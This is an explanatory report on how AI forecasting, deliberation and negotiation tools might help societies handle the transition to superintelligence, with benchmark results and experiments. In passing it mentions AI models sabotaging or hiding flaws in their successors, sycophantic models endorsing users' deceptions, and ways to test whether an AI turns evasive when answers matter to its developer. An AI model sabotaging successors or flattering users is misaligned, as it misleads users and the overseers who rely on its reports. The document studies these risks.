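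National rivalry can have the same effect. Some people most want their own country to win, but would rather everyone die than the enemy win. Evidence that the race could kill everyone gives them little reason to stop while the enemy might get ahead.

#### How far can bargaining go?

People have suggested several deals for the old and the sick. Governments could pay older people for the extra risk of waiting. Cheap cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) might make some of them more willing to wait, as might long medically induced comas for patients whom next year's medicine could save. A less exotic idea is to speed up AI for healthcare, since narrower systems could bring large medical benefits without superintelligence. If better medicine cut the 75-year-old's extra chance of dying from 30% to 15%, she would prefer the faster course only at risks below about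 19%.

These deals have limits. Somebody has to set the terms, and the terms favour some people over others. A person watching a parent die may find no payment enough. One supporter of the tools concedes that people who insist on gambling with everyone else's lives will basically have to lose, but hopes that most partisans act from concern, fear and loyalty, which are compatible with many compromises once people feel safe. Forethought also accepts that very deep disagreements about values might remain even with much better tools.

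A reader of the societal uplift post raised a worse possibility, that the tools might produce a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally but wrong about something important, and all hostile to one another. Better reasoning and coordination within groups doesn't automatically produce agreement between them.

How much this matters depends on who wants the gamble. If millions of pensioners lobbied for a faster schedule, a government could bargain with them or outvote them. But a single person who runs a leading laboratory or a nuclear power could refuse every bargain, and a survey of the general public would provide little evidence about such people.

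### People have reason to distrust clever arguments

An AI adviser might give a minister a seemingly faultless argument that her country should halt its most profitable industry. But groups throughout history have used very convincing arguments to get their way. If she can't reliably tell sound arguments from clever tricks, it is sensible for her to reject any argument whose conclusion is strange enough. This habit, known as epistemic learned helplessness, protects her from swindlers, but it also stops a truthful adviser from persuading her.

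Institutions have built similar caution into their rules. Courts restrict what evidence a jury may hear, and governments rely heavily on limiting what information counts in a decision. Democratic oversight and international diplomacy resist new technology partly by design. Frontier laboratories have obvious reasons to trust AI advice, but many other institutions have reasons not to.

An accurate tool can also favour one side. Elections often depend on which issue voters think the election is about, so a system that answers every question truthfully could still help one party by drawing attention to that party's favourite issue. Procedures can favour a side too, since an honest count of the same votes can produce different governments under proportional representation and first-past-the-post. People are therefore right to be suspicious of anyone who offers them a perfectly neutral way to deliberate.

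Many groups also bond over a mixture of surprising truths and blatant falsehoods. A person whose family and friends all share a false belief may lose a lot socially by giving it up, and will probably resist a tool that challenges it.

Some supporters would therefore avoid long arguments for strange conclusions. Their tools would add context to claims by showing the evidence on each side, the main alternatives, and who stands to gain. This would give people less reason to feel swindled. But laying out arguments clearly is hard, and the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone is itself a strange conclusion. A tool that leaves out such conclusions might fail in the cases where people most need it.

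A more promising answer, from Finnveden's Forethought essay, is to let people check an AI through somebody they already trust. He would like organisations with different political affiliations to be able to verify an AI's methods, or to train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether they converge. A conservative who distrusts a government's AI adviser might believe it if a conservative institute's own system agreed. Finnveden also suggests a government agency, non-partisan in practice, that would use AI to inform decisions or review how other parts of government use it. Agreement between the organisations' AIs would be good evidence only if they could have disagreed, and AIs built on the same company's model might share its mistakes.

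Supporters could also start the AI in limited roles, such as neutral arbitrator in ordinary disputes, so that people can see how well it performs. That might work, but people who trust an AI with routine matters may not trust it about something far more unusual. A minister could rely on an AI adviser's inflation forecasts for years and still ignore its first warning about superintelligence. She would have some reason to, because a good record on inflation is only weak evidence that the AI can predict an event that has never happened.

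### Somebody else may build the tools anyway

If ministers did want AI advisers, companies would compete to supply them, and the engineer's adviser could be obsolete before anyone in government trusted it. *the future will be weirder than that*, an essay on animal welfare, raises the same worry about a list of AI projects, which it criticises for having "an expiration date". Workshops that teach people to use AI, for instance, become less useful as AI gets smarter and easier to work with. The essay favours funding projects that focus on superintelligence itself over projects for the period before AGI, which will probably be short.

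Finnveden advises leaving alone problems that industry or more computing power will solve anyway, and this advice also serves as a test of whether work will last. It draws on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. By this test, a fixed series of steps that helps today's model forecast has little long-term value, because he expects future forecasters to move flexibly between considerations without one. Making AI agents generally better also fails the test, since industry will spend far more on it. Automatic question-writing passes because more computing power yields more questions to train on.

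The same is true of "past-casting", which tests models built from old data on later events. The hard part is making sure that a model hasn't read about those events. Newspapers update old articles, sometimes in ways that reveal what happened next. One early forecasting system, by Halawi and colleagues, avoided the problem by reading only a small number of websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Mistaking an old page for a new one is harmless, because the model just has less to read, but mistaking a new page for an old one may reveal the answer.

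Developers could also train a model on its data in date order, to get versions whose training data ends at different dates. They would have to commit to this before an expensive training run began, so they would first want evidence from smaller models that training in this order does not make a model worse, which an outsider could supply.

#### How do the bottlenecks shift?

In 2026 Forethought considered what happens to these projects as AI takes over more research and development. For now, several very useful tools mainly need somebody willing to build them, and the engineer could do that. But once a large compute budget can buy most of the design, coding and experiments, her labour will matter much less.

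Forethought expects other things to become scarce, including compute and adoption by the right people. Scarce compute favours rich companies and governments. Developers will also need ground truth, meaning some way to tell whether an answer is right. That is much easier to get for code than for philosophy, where a distinction may only seem to clarify a problem.

People can judge answers by hand, but this takes up a larger share of development time as AI speeds up everything else. If AI can rebuild a tool in a day but experts take three weeks to assess it, the assessment becomes the slow part.

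The scarce input differs between tools:

- Forecasting has ground truth, because events eventually settle most questions, and Forethought thinks investors are probably interested already. The best early contribution may be data, such as models whose knowledge stops at a strict date.
- Misinformation tracking depends on trust. Doing it well currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation will let anyone with enough compute compete, so Forethought sees reason to build open, auditable versions early, before people settle on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust.
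- Automated conceptual research has the worst problem with ground truth. People are poor judges of it in the moment, and training a model on their approval could make it persuasive without making it right. An outsider could look for training methods that there is some reason to think lead towards truth.

Experts take time to give their judgements, and officials take time to get used to a tool. More AI labour may not speed these up in proportion, so starting early is useful even if somebody later builds far better software in a week.

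Some supporters also argue that getting a tool sooner is valuable in itself. One argued in 2026 that a three-month lead could be very valuable even to someone who fully accepts the bitter lesson. Suppose that important decisions are spread evenly over two years, and that people start using a tool as soon as it exists. Having it three months earlier would let it inform an additional eighth of those decisions. If the decisions were clustered, the lead might cover nearly all of them or none. If a minister's department reviews new software once a year, arriving three months early could make no difference.

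AI may also make direct technical work redundant. Some people who recruit and train AI safety researchers think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. The risk of redundancy is therefore a weak reason to prefer alignment to epistemics, though it is a good reason to avoid projects whose main product is clever software.

### The internet raised the same hopes

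People had similar hopes for the internet. A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* wrote that someone told in 1980 about both the internet and the language models of 2025 would have expected the internet to help much more with coordination and sensible decisions, but in practice it was not great at either. The commenter expected language models to make things both better and worse. On this view, people who try to steer AI towards good uses should expect about as much influence as internet activists had.

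Another commenter, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative. Reputation mattered, users followed shared rules of etiquette, and many decentralised systems worked. In this account the decline began some time after Facebook's launch, when companies started measuring how often people visited and found that rage kept them engaged. The commenter thought language models were at a similar early stage and about to come under much stronger pressure from business, politics and national security.

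Neither account includes any measurements, and the second does little to support the case for outside tool-builders. If it is right, the early internet already had good tools and good habits, and companies with a financial reason to undermine them succeeded. Outsiders who build a truthful adviser would have to explain why the same thing won't happen to it.

Raymond D agreed that current models would make things both better and worse by default, but saw some advantages over the internet. The danger from AI is obvious and pressing, which might motivate people to coordinate. Power over AI is also concentrated in a few people, although they can resist outsiders as well as help them. His best point is that much of the benefit comes from helping powerful decision-makers become better informed and coordinate better. That is a much narrower task than improving what billions of people read.

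The commenter who raised the comparison was more hopeful about later AI systems that beat the best human experts at negotiation and politics. But it might be hard to show that such a system wasn't subtly helping its developer. Raymond D wanted people to test weaker versions so that everyone would know which designs worked before the stakes were high. He guessed that language models might already be superhuman at some parts of coordination.

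LessWrong is a smaller precedent. When the reader of Soares's post proposed raising humanity's competence, someone replied that LessWrong was supposedly created for that purpose. Another person answered that, if so, it had been "a laughable failure", because the site was an insular community discussing things nobody had heard of. That is unkind, and a forum is not a negotiation system, but the example suggests that people can work hard on reasoning well for years without the rest of the world picking up the habit.

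The internet's history is strongest as evidence against tools that need millions of users and a company willing to put accuracy ahead of engagement. It is much weaker evidence against a treaty inspection system, which few people would use and nobody would design to hold their attention.

### Are these projects on the critical path?

One of the more damaging criticisms comes from people who support AI for epistemics and coordination. Funders have begun to put money into the field, and an easy way to spend it is to back many start-ups and see which succeed. One supporter, writing in 2026, expected this to produce some successes but doubted that it would be enough. The start-ups could do excellent work that isn't on what project managers call the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project can finish.

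This critic thinks people's better intentions could turn into global action mostly through robust democratic oversight and international coordination, and that even a start-up in the top 1% might barely affect either. This is easy to miss because the category is so vague that almost any product that helps people think or agree could be said to belong to it. The critic thinks the wider AI risk movement also tends to adopt a new cause and then produce a lot of work that fits the label but isn't useful.

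AI-assisted deliberation is the critic's main example. An AI system might help thousands of citizens discuss a policy and find where they agree, which could overcome a major limitation of democracy. But in some of the worst futures, ordinary people lose all their leverage, perhaps because governments and companies no longer need their work. Better discussion does little for citizens then if those in charge can ignore what they decide.

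Another supporter replied that deliberation could still protect people. While citizens still have some leverage, agreeing on what they want might help them use it and keep it for longer, though not forever. The critic accepts that deliberation would help but doubts that it is necessary or anywhere near sufficient.

They disagree less about what one person should do now. The critic thinks the field is young enough for individuals to try whatever seems promising, and that start-ups will at least build skills and teach general lessons. The danger is that start-ups become the whole field. Projects would then depend on what sells, and a better meeting assistant is much easier to sell than an inspection system that two rival governments would trust.

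## How well do AI tools help people find out what is true?

AI forecasters are the best-tested tools in the field because their predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. They are also the closest product already on the market to the adviser that the engineer might build for officials.

Researchers usually mark a probability forecast with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast, and square the difference:

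- 80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 80% for an event that does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence makes the score worse. If a type of event happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, while one who says 100% will average 0.20.

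A large mistake in a forecast can make only a small difference to the score. For example, the laboratory leaders assumed a 2% chance that their models would hide a flaw in a successor, while their adviser said 15%. If 15% was right, and the leaders made the same mistake on many such questions, their average score would be only 0.017 worse than the adviser's.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

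In late 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, led the best AI systems by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting. It estimated that this gap equaled about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027.

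By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-value was about 0.15, so a real gap is more plausible there.

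ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software writes the "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, while the "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary table for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but early tables can mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that table in March, and only one still ranked above them in April.

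Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but some of its objections to ForecastBench are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench last collected human forecasts in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute that runs ForecastBench has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

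Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on market questions, and an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the entrants with enough settled market questions. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price ForecastBench had shown them, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

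This weakens the claim that AI systems match superforecasters on market questions, though it is not strong evidence that superforecasters are better. If a system can do well by copying the market price, we can learn little from the test about how it would perform on questions with no active betting market, such as whether a particular laboratory's models would sabotage their successor.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a fairer comparison. It puts a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better:

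| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 69.8%. The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935).

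Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bot mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry that bought a forecaster without checking its record could get a much worse one than it would expect from the headlines.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast, among other things, the price of oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict new data centres. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and no question ran longer than about four months.

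Still, the result has changed some minds. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that AI forecasters are now close.

#### What this means for an outsider

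Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. So an outsider can build one of the best forecasters in the world in their spare time.

Her lead might not last long. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in May 2026 ordinary chatbots, without extra forecasting software, were still far below the professionals on Metaculus. By November, the blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models only about six months behind the specialised systems and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

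Price may matter more to officials than the ranking. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, a minister's staff could get forecasts for thousands of variations on a policy.

### People do not always improve when they use the tools

Officials will usually combine an AI forecast with their own judgement, and the combination can be worse than the AI alone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a preregistered trial in which 991 people could consult an AI assistant while answering six forecasting questions. One group's assistant was designed to give good forecasting advice, while another's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical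 predictions.

Both advanced assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question produced very unusual results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. Some of the benefit may have come from talking to a capable model, whatever advice it gave.

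A newer and much smaller pilot, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), gives more reason to worry. It analysed 77 people who forecast real events from the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, with or without an AI model, and each person submitted a separate forecast. Forecasts were graded by Brier score multiplied by 100, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and four models working alone averaged 5.5.

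The 42 people who had AI fell into three groups:

- Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer, and averaged 10.4.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made, and averaged 31.7.
- Nine went back and forth with the model, exploring what might upset its forecast, and averaged 3.8.

The 42 people who used AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Those who used AI to check a prior guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The best group scored slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though Ming describes it as matching or exceeding the market.

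Ming sorted the participants by style after watching how they worked, so the styles may reflect who the people were more than what they did. Two of the groups also had only nine people each. Among participants using AI, a habit of taking other people's perspectives modestly predicted accuracy, while scores on reasoning tests did not. If a larger trial finds the same, choosing and training the officials who read forecasts could help more than improving the software further.

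Ming also gave 30 other participants a model that refused to answer and only asked questions. A larger share of them reasoned well with it, 30% compared with 21%, but those inclined to copy answers had none to copy and did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10, which would make it harder for the engineer to sell the model to a ministry.

### Advice and flattery

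A larger study, in medicine, found that people often fail to get good answers from models that can give them. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. The models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Today's models are much better, but the main problem was in the conversation, where users left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. A minister who describes her problem badly could lose the benefit of an excellent adviser in the same way.

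Sycophancy is a different problem, because users may enjoy the bad advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, flattering responses made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make up. Participants also rated these responses as better and trusted the model more.

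The experiments were about personal quarrels, so an official considering AI policy might not react the same way. But a laboratory head with a favourite plan and an impatient board has at least as much reason to enjoy being agreed with. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of an adviser's quality. An adviser is safer in this respect if people can score its predictions against events, as they can a forecaster's.

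Finnveden's essay for Forethought suggests that evaluators could catch bad advice that users like by testing people on a topic after they have talked to the AI about related matters. If people systematically answer worse than before, the AI is probably misleading them. Evaluators could also ask an AI similar questions that differ mainly in whether the answer matters to its developer, and check whether it becomes evasive when the answer does matter.

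### Changing the minds of the public

AI can sometimes correct false beliefs among the public. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation, while the control group talked to it about something unrelated.

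Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false. In a follow-up by Boissin, Costello and colleagues in 2025, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In another follow-up, the original team told the model to persuade people without using facts, and the effect disappeared.

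This is good evidence that people with strange beliefs don't simply ignore arguments. It is weaker evidence that an AI could settle a dispute about superintelligence, because the researchers chose theories with plenty of counter-evidence and told the model which way to argue. When experts disagree, nobody can be very confident which way the model should argue.

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one, so AI persuasion helps people find the truth only if it works better for true claims than for false ones. Forethought proposes measuring this difference, and Finnveden's essay cites a test in which 2024 models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones.

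#### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, relies on ordinary users to judge which notes are helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political side decide, so X uses what people call a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people with different views both rate well. It fits an equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

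X's algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so X does not ask raters about their politics. The algorithm attributes as much of a note's support as possible to shared viewpoint and counts only the rest as helpfulness.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1, all are equally generous, and the overall average is 0.3. All 90 like the first note and all ten reject it, so it has 90% approval. The equation gives it a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. A second note gets 80% approval from both sides, so its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X normally requires a helpfulness of about 0.4, so it would show the second note and hide the first, even though the first is more popular.

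AI can also write notes for this system. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker, Baxter and Saveski, 2024) used a language model to combine existing notes on a post into many candidates, then chose among them with a model that predicted how a varied group of users would rate them. Participants preferred the result to the best existing human note about 75% of the time. In 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, but human ratings still determine which ones appear.

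These notes help most when the facts are available and people on both sides will accept them. But approval from both sides only shows that they agree, and both can be wrong. If nearly everyone underestimates a new danger, they may rate an accurate warning as unhelpful, and the algorithm will hide it.

### The questions that leaders would ask

The head of an AI lab deciding whether to automate research wants to know how much starting now, instead of in six months, would raise the risk of catastrophe. That question is unlike those in most forecasting tournaments, and researchers know much less about how well AI answers it.

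According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models around late 2025 on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if somebody does something. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to grasp the idea of a conditional properly. As of November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test.

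Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether one thing causes another. For example, if laboratories pause mainly when their models have already done something alarming, a correct forecast could give a higher probability of accidents in years with a pause, even if every pause makes an accident less likely. A leader who read that forecast as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing increases the risk.

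AI might get around this by making a separate forecast for each of many combinations of circumstances, including whether the models had already misbehaved. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the general idea in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play it many times, and compare the results with the AI's forecasts. No one can replay the race to superintelligence, so researchers would have to hope that forecasting skill in the game carries over.

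AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of mathematical problems) that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly when the technology changes this fast. Some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem, because AI's abilities rise together, so several wrong forecasts may amount to one mistake. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would lead to.

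Forecasters have also overestimated AI's effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters and 47 biosecurity and virology experts to predict the results of a trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. AI was less useful than most of them expected. The median forecaster also thought that 12% of the novices without AI would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. A leader therefore can't correct for forecasters' errors just by assuming that everything will happen sooner than predicted.

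Psychologists found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away, but many decisions about the transition depend on what happens over years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over several years. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test that claim rigorously.

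### From a forecast to a decision

ForecastBench and Metaculus record whose forecasts were right, but cannot record whether an official or the head of an AI lab acted differently because of them. The experiments on advice and false beliefs used volunteers with little power over AI.

The closest evidence comes from traders. FutureSearch lets its AI bet on a prediction market when its forecast differs from the market price, and between June and September 2026 it made 6% on an initial $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and the biggest returns owe a lot to luck. Traders act on forecasts because they profit when the forecasts are right, whereas a minister who acts on a correct warning may get no credit, because the disaster she prevented never happens.

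Some AI forecasting start-ups sell to governments. These sales are evidence of demand for the forecasts, but officials may want them to support decisions they have already made. Good Judgment says that AI has not matched its superforecasters on questions from decision-makers, though it describes the sample as small and keeps people involved in every forecast.

According to Astral Codex Ten, politicians are hard to convince, but people in the AI safety community already take forecasts seriously. The blog suggests starting with that community's own decisions about grants and policy. For example, a funder could ask an AI forecaster which of two research projects is more likely to produce a result that a laboratory adopts within a year, and allocate money accordingly. The funder could then check the forecast when the year is over.

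## How well do AI tools help people reach and keep agreements?

Two companies that believe the same forecast can still fail to act on it, because they have to agree on what to do and then keep the agreement. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are discussing a cap on the size of their next training runs. Both think larger runs would be dangerous, and each fears the other will cheat. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them on an invented scale, with Alder's value first.

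| | Birch keeps the cap | Birch cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a deal, the two laboratories, Alder and Birch, both race, which is worth 1 to each. A cap that both kept would be worth 3 to each, but they may never find terms they can both accept. If Alder cares most about how low the cap is and Birch cares most about how soon it ends, a low cap that ends early could suit both. They could easily miss that deal by arguing about one issue at a time, and an AI negotiator could help them find it.

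Signing the deal doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If Birch keeps the cap, Alder gets 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If Birch cheats, Alder gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping the cap. Alder therefore does better by cheating whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. They need a verifier that would detect cheating in time for the other laboratory to respond.

Now suppose that Birch expects to win the race and values it at 6. Birch would lose 3 by accepting a cap that both sides kept, while Alder would gain only 2. Even if they could trade these values like money, Alder couldn't pay Birch enough to sign. Neither a negotiator nor a verifier solves this problem or that of a leader who prefers the gamble.

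### Finding common ground

The best-known AI tool for finding common ground is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Its developers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. A group of about five people spends around 15 minutes on each question:

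1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
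6. The system uses their criticisms to produce revised statements by the same method, and the participants rank those too.

The simulated election can favour a compromise that few people would put first. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants a trial in local elections. If the trial is everyone else's second choice, it beats each alternative by three votes to two. The voting rule also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay about the system, this election does more than any other component to produce statements that groups strongly endorse.

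*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain that tested an AI system for writing statements that summarize a group's opinions. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

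The human mediators were amateurs and couldn't revise their statements after hearing criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a skilled diplomat. The system's speed is probably more useful than its advantage over the amateurs, since it produced a statement in seconds and they needed several minutes.

In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. People who disagreed with their group's majority made up 29% of members on average. The first statements gave their views almost exactly that weight, while the revised statements gave them a weight of 36%.

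The process also left groups a little less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. For groups of five, that is equivalent to one person switching from the minority to the majority in every five groups. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so private mediation may matter more than AI.

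The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, and again found more agreement after deliberation. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If a group knows nothing about AI training, the system may produce a well-written statement that repeats the group's shared mistakes.

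Later work raises doubts about whether people would use such a system, and whether they would trust it for the right reasons. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system could produce, so some might change their minds. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine too much because they thought it more objective than it is. Its developers had to choose how to train the models and count the rankings, and other choices could have produced other statements.

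Mass use is also limited because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but it would also mean that nobody has to listen to an opponent. Alder and Birch need to agree on terms, but they have few decision-makers, so they don't need representatives to save time.

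### Bargaining over terms

Anger can ruin a deal that would suit both sides of a dispute. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave some disputants an AI mediator, some an inexperienced human mediator, and some no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped people find better deals when they had a lot to trade, but this evidence was only marginally significant.

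AI can also prepare people before they meet a mediator. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people who prepared with an AI system reported broadly similar gains in trust and confidence to people who prepared with human mediators. The system predicted what people wanted with 36% less error than the human mediators did. These were short-term results from one scenario, and feeling ready to negotiate doesn't guarantee a better deal.

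A more ambitious use is to let AI do the bargaining. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the AI. An adviser recommends moves, a coach comments on moves the person has proposed, and a delegate negotiates alone. The head of Alder would probably accept an adviser long before a delegate, but much of the recent evidence is about delegates.

AI delegates can reach agreements, but they often miss good trades. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. For example, Alder's agent might correctly infer that Birch cares most about the end date and offer an earlier one, but not ask for a lower cap in return. Opening offers heavily influenced the final terms, regardless of what the parties valued. When the researchers made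 agents state what they wanted for each concession before making an offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

This is a problem for agents that bargain with each other, and a neutral system might avoid much of it. If Alder and Birch both told it how they valued ten possible caps, ten end dates and ten lists of exempt projects, it could compare all 1,000 combinations. According to Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, automated negotiation is most promising for talks like these, which cover several issues at once. The system would still need honest answers from both sides.

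#### Does the stronger model win?

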